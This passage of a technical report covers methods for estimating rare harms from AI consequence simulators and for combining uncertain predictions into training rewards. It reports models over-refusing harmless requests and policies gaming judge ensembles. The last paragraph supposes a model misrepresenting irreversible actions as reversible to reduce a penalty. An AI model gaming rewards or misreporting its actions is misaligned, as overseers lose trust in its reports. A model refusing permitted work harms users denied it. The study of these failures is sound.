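Suppose the simulator writes data loss 0.1% of the time and the proposal writes it 20% of the time, with no other difference between them. Each loss then gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. Among 500 rollouts from the proposal, about 100 contain a loss, and the estimate is

100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.1%

with a standard error of about 0.009 percentage points. Five hundred ordinary rollouts would contain no loss 61% of the time, and their standard error would be 0.14 points. Matching the precision of importance sampling would take about 125,000 ordinary rollouts.

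In practice the gains are smaller, because a proposal usually changes much more than the frequency of one outcome, which makes the weights vary from rollout to rollout. Angell and colleagues used modified versions of each model as proposals and report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They compared their estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary samples, but left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore does not test their smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

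The estimate is right on average only if the proposal gives some probability to every harmful rollout the simulator could generate, but even then a single estimate can be unreliable. Suppose half of the simulator's 0.1% comes from script errors and half from disk failures, and the proposal generates script errors 20% of the time but disk failures only 0.01% of the time. In 95% of attempts, 500 rollouts contain no disk failure, and the estimate is about 0.05%, half the correct value. In most of the others, a single disk failure with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1.05%. An analyst who makes only one attempt will probably get an estimate that looks stable but is too low. Importance sampling therefore works best for harms that someone has already identified and built into the proposal.

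The method also requires the probabilities P(x) and Q(x). Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, which developers of commercial models generally don't give out.

Small changes in a prompt can shift an estimate more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. In one example, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would comply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. That was the most extreme of the 25 rewordings, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. If a simulator is this sensitive, its rate of data loss for one description of the migration may be a poor guide to its rate for another. The firm would learn more from a few hundred rollouts spread over many descriptions than from a very precise estimate for one.

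### Reaching the tail in steps

A rare event is sometimes the last of several less rare steps. If 10% of outages last over four hours, 10% of those last over a day, and 10% of those last over a week, the chance of an outage longer than a week is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

An analyst can estimate each of the three factors from about 100 rollouts, or 300 in all. With 300 ordinary rollouts, there would be only a 26% chance of seeing at least one week-long outage. At each stage, the analyst keeps the rollouts that passed the previous threshold and generates variations of them that also pass it.

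*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. The researchers vary the prompts and keep those whose answers pass each threshold, so they don't need access to the model's weights. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but warn that these are not rates to expect in actual use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. The method also needs a scale on which mild cases lead toward severe ones, so it suits the length of an outage better than data loss that occurs without warning in an otherwise normal migration.

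### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Another approach estimates risks beyond the tested cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that a given prompt produces some unwanted answer. They want the highest such probability among, say, 100,000 prompts when they have tested only 1,000. They convert each p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

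and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls roughly along a straight line once the score is high enough:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast continues as follows:

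| Prompts | Highest probability expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | extrapolated |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using up to 1,000 prompts to fit the forecast and up to 90,000 to check it. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten may be enough to plan a deployment, but in the database example it is the difference between 0.1% and 1%. The method also fits a line to only ten scores and assumes that the prompts in use resemble those tested.

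### From the model's tail to the world's

All three methods measure how often a model produces a given output. Their results hold for real migrations only if the simulator writes about data loss as often as it happens in comparable cases, the judge recognizes a loss in a rollout, and later migrations resemble those in the test. Only records of real outcomes can show whether these conditions are met.

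The mathematics applies directly to the world if the probabilities come from real-world data. Suppose the firm's records show that a disk fills up during 0.1% of migrations. The firm can deliberately fill the disk on 20% of its test copies and give each resulting loss a weight of 0.005. The result estimates the real risk from full disks, as long as the copies behave like the original. It doesn't include any fault the firm didn't simulate.

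If the firm has enough recorded outage lengths, it can also use extreme value theory without a language model, but it still has to assume that the longest outages follow the same pattern as other long ones.

### Listing harms before answering

Prompting takes much less compute than sampling thousands of rollouts. A common prompting method is based on the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns this exercise into a prompt for safer answers. The model lists specific ways its response could cause harm, explains the consequences of each, sets rules to prevent them, and then responds.

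They tested the prompt on requests that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. Three language models rated the harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over three small open models, harmfulness was 3.22 with no special prompt, 2.62 with a plain safety instruction and 2.19 with the harm list. The plain instruction alone produced more than half of the improvement. Longer lists did not always help. A model with 32 billion parameters did best with two to five lines of reasoning about harm and slightly worse with more, while one with 72 billion did best with five to nine.

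This is evidence of safer answers, not better forecasts. Nobody checked whether the listed harms were likely or whether the lists left out important ones. All the requests in this test were harmful, so a model could score well by refusing everything.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that began with lists of harms. It gave no unsafe answers in the test, but it refused 98% of harmless requests from a separate set. They trained another copy on the same material, rewritten to list positive goals instead of harms. The two copies were equally safe and refused equally often, so thinking about harm in particular made no measurable difference at this stage. The comparison doesn't show whether thinking about harm matters in a prompt, because both copies had simply learned to refuse. A larger model that also went through reinforcement learning had a false refusal rate of 36%, and adding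 a penalty for refusing safe requests reduced it only to 32%.

### Prompts for better probabilities

The most systematic test of prompting found that it did little to improve forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 ForecastBench questions with each prompt. The table shows the estimated effect on the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement, and the forecasts' average distance from 50%.

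| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | | 13.4 points |
| Frequency among similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Historical base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Warning against overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Breaking the event down | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
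| Proposing, evaluating and selecting | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found small but significant gains for the frequency and base-rate prompts. A second experiment combined several prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. It found no gain from combining prompts that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. One multi-step prompt written by expert human forecasters clearly reduced accuracy.

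These results provide almost no evidence about rare harms. Correcting a forecast of 0.1% to a true 1% improves the expected Brier score by 0.000081, which is about 170 times smaller than the largest gain in the table. A premortem could have fixed every such error in the test without visibly changing the scores. The models were also given only the question, and they are now two years old. The experiment does show that a method that sounds rigorous can make forecasts worse, since the Bayesian prompt made them bolder and less accurate.

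### Naming the decisive questions in advance

A firm might ask the simulator what its forecast depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested this approach. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For example, when a model forecast whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, it named the airline's cash reserves as a key question beforehand. Its rollouts also varied in how much weight they gave to a rival's recent bankruptcy.

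The researchers listed the cruxes that a model named in advance and those found by comparing pairs of rollouts. They grouped cruxes with the same meaning and measured the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. Since many groups contain only one crux, they compared this share with the share they got after randomly shuffling the cruxes between the two lists. They repeated the procedure with cruxes that a model extracted from a single rollout.

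| Forecasts | Cruxes compared with those from many rollouts | Shared groups | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 59 basketball games | From one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| 15 Metaculus questions | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| 15 Metaculus questions | From one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

A share below the shuffled figure means that the two lists cover different factors, not that random guesses would have done better. Missing information can't explain the result for basketball, because the model that named the cruxes had all the scouting reports used in the forecasts. It might explain part of the gap on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the model saw only the question while the rollouts used web searches.

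For the basketball games, the number of distinct cruxes rose from about four with two rollouts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. For the Metaculus questions, it levelled off at about five within a dozen rollouts. A few rollouts may therefore be enough for some questions and far too few for others.

The study used mostly small models, and a language model decided which questions meant the same thing. The study also counted every crux equally, whether it would shift a forecast by one point or reverse it. Comparing rollouts also can't show the firm a fact that all of them omit. If one rollout in nine mentions that the database has no other copy, the comparison can reveal this because that rollout differs from the rest.

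### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long used checklists to find harms that nobody has thought of. In an early pilot, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) combined one such method with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3. They described a water heater and, for each of its control actions, asked whether a dangerous temperature could result if the action did not happen, happened too early or too late, or stopped too soon. Applied to the migration, the "too early" question would bring up a backup that misses the last day's records, a harm that a general question about data loss might not reveal.

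Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful and 59% contained an error. Quality fell as the heater became more complicated, with errors in 3 of 6 answers for the simplest version and 29 of 44 for the most complicated. The description also told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides those listed. Without that sentence, it had suggested others, such as the water freezing. Those suggestions got in the way of the experiment, but they are what a search for omitted harms needs.

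In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, August 2026), an analyst chooses a harmful outcome, such as an emergency landing, and a language model writes a sequence of events that could lead to it, along with a list of causes. The configuration that the researchers judged best overall included three past reports in the prompt, and 13% of its outputs were invalid, for example because they ended in a different outcome. Fine-tuning the same model hardly changed this rate when the prompt included the reports (12%), but raised it from 4% to 97% when the prompt did not. The lists of causes were always valid when a separate search algorithm supplied them and the language model wrote only the story.

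Mascia and colleagues use their system to find scenarios, and they state that it does not predict how likely an event is. Each scenario made this way has a plausibility score, which counts how many combinations of its causes appear at least once in past incident reports with the same outcome. Two causes that have each led to the outcome, but never together, score 1. If they have also led to it together, they score 2, whether that happened once or a thousand times. Frequencies in the reports would not provide a probability either, because pilots and controllers submit the reports voluntarily.

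They measured each scenario's realism by how closely it resembled a real report they had held back. They acknowledge that a scenario unlike any report may still be plausible, so a search for unprecedented accidents would need a different test, such as asking experts whether each scenario could happen.

### Several outcomes, and the parts of one

Instead of drawing 3,000 rollouts, the firm can ask the model for ten possible outcomes in one answer, with a probability for each, and specify that some should be below 1%. This may bring up data loss immediately, but the probability the model states can differ from the share of rollouts that contain the loss, and the firm can tell which is closer to the truth only from records. A model asked about the tail can still estimate it inaccurately, as the models' low upper estimates for measles cases showed.

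Listing outcomes can also change their total probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed support theory to explain why people judge an event likelier once someone lists its parts. In the theory, each description of an event has some support s, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

and a description that lists the parts of A has at least as much support as one that doesn't. Suppose "data loss" has a support of 1 and "no data loss" has 99, which gives 1%. If "a script error, a full disk or the wrong target" has a support of 2, the judgment rises to 2/101, or about 2%, although the person has learned nothing new about the database. This is an improvement if the first figure was too low because the person forgot about full disks. If 1% was right, the list has doubled a correct estimate.

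Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt for breaking an event down, which is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. The average forecast was 46.0% with that prompt and 45.3% with the plain request, so there was no general rise. But breaking an event down may involve both steps that all have to happen, which would lower the probability, and alternative routes to the event, which would raise it. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model for the chance of data loss, ask for the chance of each separate cause in other conversations, and then compare the single estimate and the combined one with real outcomes.

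Until someone has done this for a particular simulator, adding up the probabilities in a long list is risky. If the simulator writes "0.1%" beside any harm that seems remote, a list of 20 separate harms adds up to about 2%. That is above the firm's 0.46% threshold for every migration, so the decision would depend on the length of the list.

### The cost of false alarms

When the harm is severe, many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent it. A missing backup costs the firm 1,503 and an unnecessary one costs 7, so preventing one loss offsets the cost of about 215 false alarms. The next table uses the earlier example, in which half of the databases have another copy and carry no risk, while the shortcut has a 2% risk for the rest. The firm makes a backup whenever the simulator raises an alarm. The 36% and 98% are false-refusal rates from InvThink, used only as examples.

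| Risky databases flagged | Safe databases flagged | Average value per migration |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −5.1 |
| All | 98% | +3.1 |
| All | 36% | +5.2 |
| All | None | +6.5 |

Even a simulator that flags nearly everything is far better than one that flags nothing, but it is hardly better than a rule to always make a backup, which is worth +3.

If losing the data did 15 units of harm instead of 1,500, the shortcut would be the better choice for every database, with an average value of +9.75. A simulator that correctly flagged every risky database would then lower the average to +6.5, because the firm would give up 7 units on each one to avoid an expected loss of less than one unit. A list of possible harms therefore needs at least a rough probability and severity for each item before anyone acts on it.

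People may also stop responding to alarms. In the third row, 68 of every 100 migrations raise an alarm, and only about one of those 68 would have lost data. If engineers overrode half of these alarms at random, the average value would fall from +5.2 to about +0.1, which is worse than always making a backup without a simulator.

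## How should uncertain predictions be combined into one reward?

A consequence simulator can produce many rollouts of one action, and a developer can run several simulators or judges. Training requires a single number for each action, so the developer has to choose how to combine the predictions. The simplest rule is to average them. More cautious rules give extra weight to bad or uncertain predictions to try to offset a simulator's errors about rare harms.

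### Spread and disagreement

Predictions about an action can differ because the outcome is uncertain or because simulators assign it different probabilities. A simulator that assigns data loss a 1% probability will generate mostly good rollouts and a few terrible ones, even if 1% is exactly right. This variation within one simulator is called spread. If one simulator assigns a probability of 0.1% and another assigns 1.9%, at least one of them is wrong. This difference between simulators is called disagreement.

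Whether to penalize spread in the predicted outcomes depends on the firm. A firm that runs thousands of migrations and can absorb a loss may use the expected value, while one that a single loss would ruin has reason to be more careful. Disagreement between predictions is a sign of error. It calls for caution even in a firm that doesn't mind risk, because training favors actions that the simulator overrates.

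Pooling rollouts from different simulators can hide the disagreement between them. The two simulators above give the shortcut values of +8.49 and −18.69, which average −5.1. If a developer pools equal numbers of their rollouts, the variance is about 22,570, and disagreement accounts for only 185 of that. A penalty on the pooled variance would therefore almost entirely penalize the spread within each simulator's rollouts. The developer can avoid this by calculating one value per simulator and then comparing those values. "The minimum" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the lower simulator's value, −18.69, or the worst rollout, −1,500.

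### The rules

Write r₁ to rₙ for the predictions, which can be the rollouts of one simulator or the values from several.

- **Mean:** (1/n) Σ rᵢ. This ignores both spread and disagreement.
- **Minimum:** min rᵢ. Across simulators, it protects against overrating as long as at least one of them does not overrate the action.
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance. It lowers the reward wherever predictions differ, and λ sets by how much.
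- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average of the worst share α of the predictions, for example the worst 5%. It is mainly a rule for spread.
- **Entropic average:** −β ln((1/n) Σ e^(−rᵢ/β)). Bad predictions get exponentially more weight, and a smaller β makes the rule more cautious. It can serve for either kind of uncertainty.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to rollouts of the shortcut, with α = 5%, λ = 0.001 and β = 1,000. The backup is worth +3 under every rule.

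| Rule | One loss in 100 rollouts | One loss in 1,000 rollouts | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.1 | +8.5 | +10 |
| Variance penalty | −27.7 | +6.2 | +10 |
| Entropic average | −24.7 | +6.5 | +10 |
| CVaR | −292 | −20.2 | +10 |
| Minimum | −1,500 | −1,500 | +10 |

In the first column, the mean already favours the backup, so the more cautious rules don't change the choice. In the middle column, the mean favours the shortcut, but CVaR and the minimum reject it. Rejecting it is right if the simulator has underestimated a 1% risk tenfold, but the firm gives up about 5.5 units if the risk really is 0.1%. In the last column, every rule gives +10 because no rollout contains the harm. A set of 100 rollouts often misses a loss that the simulator generates 1% of the time, and if the simulator never generates the loss, every set misses it.

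CVaR needs care when many predictions are identical. A common definition takes the average of all outcomes at or below the 5% quantile. Here that quantile is +10, every outcome is at or below it, and the "worst 5%" comes out at −5.1, the plain mean. A formula that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use in training avoids the problem:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) × average of max(η − rᵢ, 0) }

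With η = 10 and α = 0.05, this is 10 − 20 × 15.1 = −292.

The strength of the variance penalty depends on the units. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the mean by 100 but the variance by 10,000, so a λ chosen for dollars is 100 times too strict for cents. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which changes by the same factor as the mean when the units change.

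### One principle behind four rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all the rules except CVaR are versions of one idea. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences.) They imagine an adversary who replaces the forecast p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

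min over Q of { average reward under Q + β × KL(Q‖p) }

The solution is the entropic average. In the first column of the table, the adversary's best move is to raise the chance of data loss from 1% to 4.4%. A very large β makes any change too expensive, which leaves the mean. As β approaches zero, changes cost nothing and all the probability moves to the worst outcome, which gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the entropic average is exactly

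mean − variance / (2β)

so the variance penalty is the same rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Data loss is far from normally distributed, so the variance formula breaks down when caution is strong. With β = 1 and one loss in 100, the entropic average is −1,495, but the variance formula gives −11,292, even though no outcome is worse than −1,500. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten reward models, of which eight rate a response highly and two don't. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate anything more detailed. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of 71%. For heavy-tailed rewards, they suggest CVaR. They explain what each rule assumes but report no experiments to show which works best.

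### What ensembles of reward models achieved

The main early test of these rules for language models is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained five small reward models to imitate a much larger one, which stood in for human preferences. The five used the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to mimic disagreement among human raters. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the ensemble and measured whether its score from the larger reward model kept rising.

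With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. True quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it declined under the mean when labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented a decline only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which considerably reduced its performance.

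These gains are large, but they are gains in average quality. The large model scored ordinary answers to ordinary instructions, so the experiments did not test rare severe harms.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β, which controls the strength of the caution, equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they say the two need not match. Coste and colleagues typically used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their experiments. With β at that value, the entropic average of five members is always within 0.02 of the minimum, so a developer who set β this way would in effect be using the minimum.

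### Errors that all the judges share

An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. If five simulators all leave out data loss and each returns a value of +10, the variance is zero and the minimum is still +10. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random seeds helped more than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Reward Model Ensembles* used the less diverse kind, so its results may understate what a more diverse ensemble can do.

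More recent training runs show the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why the scores give no warning. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. With J judges,

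variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Adding more judges reduces only the independent part of their error, and disagreement among them measures only that part. The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives the shortcut a 7, either it deserves a 7 or they have all missed the same danger.

In one test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the errors of additional judges were just as correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. This estimate may be too pessimistic because the test used another model to measure true quality, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by all four judges.

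The remedy is a large amount of outside evidence, such as real outcomes. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how far selection can go wrong by comparing judges' scores with two outside measures of quality. With their 80 pairs of answers, the limit was as wide as the whole scale, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Making the members more varied is easier. Zhai and colleagues found that reward models sharing most of their parameters were too alike to reveal uncertainty, so they added a training term that pushes the members apart. This can give the members different blind spots, but the developer still can't tell from the scores whether they all share one.

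### The most pessimistic member decides

Taking the minimum rejects more safe actions as the ensemble grows. Suppose each simulator wrongly predicts a disaster for 5% of safe actions, independently of the others. With five simulators, the minimum rejects 23% of safe actions, and with 20 it rejects 64%. Adding simulators also doesn't correct an omission that they all share. One badly made simulator that raises alarms at random can determine the reward for every action it flags. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team found that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were closely related.

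Averaging the two lowest values out of five, which is CVaR applied to the ensemble members, limits this damage because one outlier can't lower the result as far. It also weakens the protection when only one simulator predicts a real danger. The scores don't distinguish that simulator from a faulty one, so someone has to read its rollouts.

Experiments so far don't settle which rule selects best. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The choice was correct on 10.0% of problems with the mean and on 10.8% with the minimum, a difference of one problem. The best single judge chose correctly on 7.5%. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the test contained no severe errors.

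*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to the models being trained instead of to reward scores. Direct preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into parts and trains one model on each. It then combines the models by giving each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose three models choose the shortcut with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 1%, and otherwise choose the backup. Leaving out an adjustment that puts the models on a common scale, the minima are 1% for the shortcut and 60% for the backup. After these are rescaled to sum to 100%, the combined model takes the shortcut about 1.6% of the time.

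On a benchmark of general instructions, a language-model judge preferred PEPO's answers over those of the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The better of two rival cautious methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three members were enough. For two of the models tested, adding more made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from.

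Barla and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose choices the data cover well. This is a sensible aim for rare harms because it discourages a model from choosing answers the data don't cover. However, the proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, and the amount of data it requires grows as e^R, where R is the range of the true rewards. For a range of 1,510, that amount is far too large for the guarantee to be of practical use. The experiments, again, measured average quality.

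### Training on the worst results

CVaR can also be used in training. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) had a model write batches of responses and scored each response. They first updated the model using whole batches, so that it would also learn from good responses, and then gradually narrowed the updates to the lowest-scoring responses. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue offensive comments without being offensive.

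For the most negative film reviews, GPT-2's continuations had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training. Results on the offensive comments improved too, but the text became slightly less natural. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts normal writing, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

The "tail" in this experiment consists of the hardest prompts, which are neither rare nor severe in their consequences. In the settings the researchers compared, the model trained on the worst 20 to 40% of each batch. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses would hardly ever appear in that portion.

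Liu and colleagues extended the method so that one model can work at many levels of caution. During training, the model receives a value of α with each prompt and learns to improve the worst fraction α of its responses. The user can then set α without retraining. The table gives harmlessness scores (higher is safer) for a 70-million-parameter model on prompts that could lead to harmful answers.

| Model | Average of worst 20% of responses | Average of worst 80% |
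|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did about as well as models trained for one level. Training on the worst 10% also gave better results over the worst 80% than training on the worst 90% did, so caution does not appear to have made the results worse. But the score measures only harmlessness, and an evasive answer can be harmless. The main experiments also did not test any fraction smaller than the worst 10%.

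Both methods focus on the responses that the reward scores lowest, which doesn't help when the reward is wrong. In the earlier example, where 1% of an agent's proposals were overrated shortcuts, the lowest-scoring 20% are all backups. The agent can raise the average of its lowest-scoring 20% from +3 to +8.49 by always taking the shortcut. A developer has to apply CVaR to the rollouts of each proposed action, before training compares the proposals, to help with the firm's problem. With one loss in 1,000 rollouts, the shortcut would then score −20.2 and training would favour the backup.

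### How cautious is cautious enough?

Strong caution tends to favour doing nothing. Suppose that even a migration with a backup has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in the loss of the data, and that not migrating is worth zero. The expected value of migrating is still +2.85, but its worst-5% average is

0.002 × (−1,500) + 0.998 × 3 = −0.006

so the CVaR rule says never to migrate. The minimum goes further. With enough rollouts, every real action eventually turns up a −1,500, and the rule can no longer tell a careful migration from a reckless one. Earlier results show where this leads in practice: a reversed gate made agents safer by blocking nearly everything, and a model trained on lists of harms refused 98% of harmless requests.

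Treating inaction as an action with its own consequences solves part of the problem. If keeping the old database carries a 0.1% chance of losing the data, that option's worst-5% average is −30, and migrating with a backup is now the better choice under the same rule. A chatbot's refusal can also do harm, such as when someone needs medical information, but a judge that scores only the harm in a response will not count that harm.

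Even when inaction is one of the options, someone has to choose the level of caution. For a loss with probability q below α, CVaR gives the same value as the mean would if the probability were q/α. The worst-5% rule therefore treats every rare loss as 20 times more likely than forecast. The firm switches to the backup when the forecast probability of the loss reaches 0.023% instead of 0.46%, and under a worst-1% rule it would switch at 0.0046%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose α. In other fields, regulators set it or analysts try several values, and studies of energy systems often use values between 1% and 10%.

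The choice is partly a value judgment, even if the firm uses the mean, because that treats any risk as equivalent to its expected loss. Caution is often used both to correct underestimates and to protect against disaster, but these are better handled separately. The firm should first use its records to correct known underestimates, whatever its attitude to risk. Using the worst-5% rule to correct them would overcorrect a tenfold error and inflate the accurate forecasts. After the correction, the people who would bear the loss from a disaster have a better claim than the simulator's developer to decide how much expected value to give up for protection against it.

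### A separate limit on catastrophe

Combining everything into one number allows a large enough gain to outweigh any risk. If the shortcut yielded +20 instead of +10, its expected value with a 1% chance of data loss would be +4.8, which is higher than the backup's. The firm could instead set a separate limit, such as a maximum 0.2% chance of data loss, and choose the best action within that limit. The shortcut would then be ruled out however much time it saved.

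The limit has to apply to the probability of disaster or to the tail of the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues criticize an earlier method for limiting the average harmfulness of a model's outputs, because very safe outputs can offset harmful ones.

With a limit on probability, the firm doesn't have to put an exact value on the loss, which is useful when −1,500 is little more than a guess or when the damage would fall on customers. The limit is less useful when the value is well known, because a firm that would lose 1,500 units and could absorb the loss is turning down profitable risks. The firm also needs a limit on total risk, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 independent migrations has a 0.1% risk, all of them are allowed, but the chance of at least one loss is 63%.

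A limit doesn't make the forecast more accurate. If the simulator puts a 1% risk at 0.1%, the shortcut passes. Training with a limit may even concentrate the errors, because the most profitable actions that pass will include those whose risk the simulator underestimates. The firm can instead require evidence that the risk is low, rather than accept a low estimate. For a limit of 0.2% and 95% confidence, that would take about 1,500 rollouts without a loss. Unlike the mean, this test holds back an action until there is enough evidence, but the shortcut will still pass if the simulator never generates a data loss.

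### A floor for harms that nobody listed

A firm that suspects omissions can reserve some probability for harms missing from the forecast. Suppose no rollout mentions data loss, and the firm adds a probability f of an unlisted harm as bad as losing the data. The shortcut is then worth

(1 − f) × 10 + f × (−1,500) = 10 − 1,510f

It looks as if any floor above the firm's usual threshold of 0.46% would lead it to choose the backup.

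That holds only if the backup has no floor. If the firm adds the same floor to both options, the backup is worth 3 − 1,503f, and the shortcut's advantage is

(10 − 1,510f) − (3 − 1,503f) = 7 × (1 − f)

which is positive for every f below 100%. A uniform floor therefore never changes the ranking of the two options. It does make both look worse than doing nothing, if doing nothing has no floor. With f = 0.5%, the backup falls to −4.5, and the firm stops migrating.

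A floor has to reflect differences between actions to be useful. The backup's main benefit is that it limits the damage from problems nobody foresaw. Suppose an unlisted failure costs 20 units when a backup exists, for the time it takes to restore the data, and 1,500 when it doesn't. With a floor of 0.5%, the values become

- Shortcut: 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,500 = +2.45
- Backup: 0.995 × 3 − 0.005 × 20 = +2.89

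and the firm makes the backup, although no rollout mentioned data loss. The choice changes once the floor exceeds about 0.47%. This is the only calculation in this section that protects the firm from a complete omission, and it works because someone has judged in advance which actions can be undone.

The size of the floor matters as much as any forecast, so the firm should base it on records where it can. If 10 of its last 2,000 irreversible changes caused a serious harm that no forecast had mentioned, 0.5% is a reasonable starting floor for the next such change. The firm would need separate figures for different kinds of action, and ten cases leave a wide margin of error. There seems to be no published test of such floors in training. A model trained this way might learn to present irreversible actions as reversible to get the smaller deduction.
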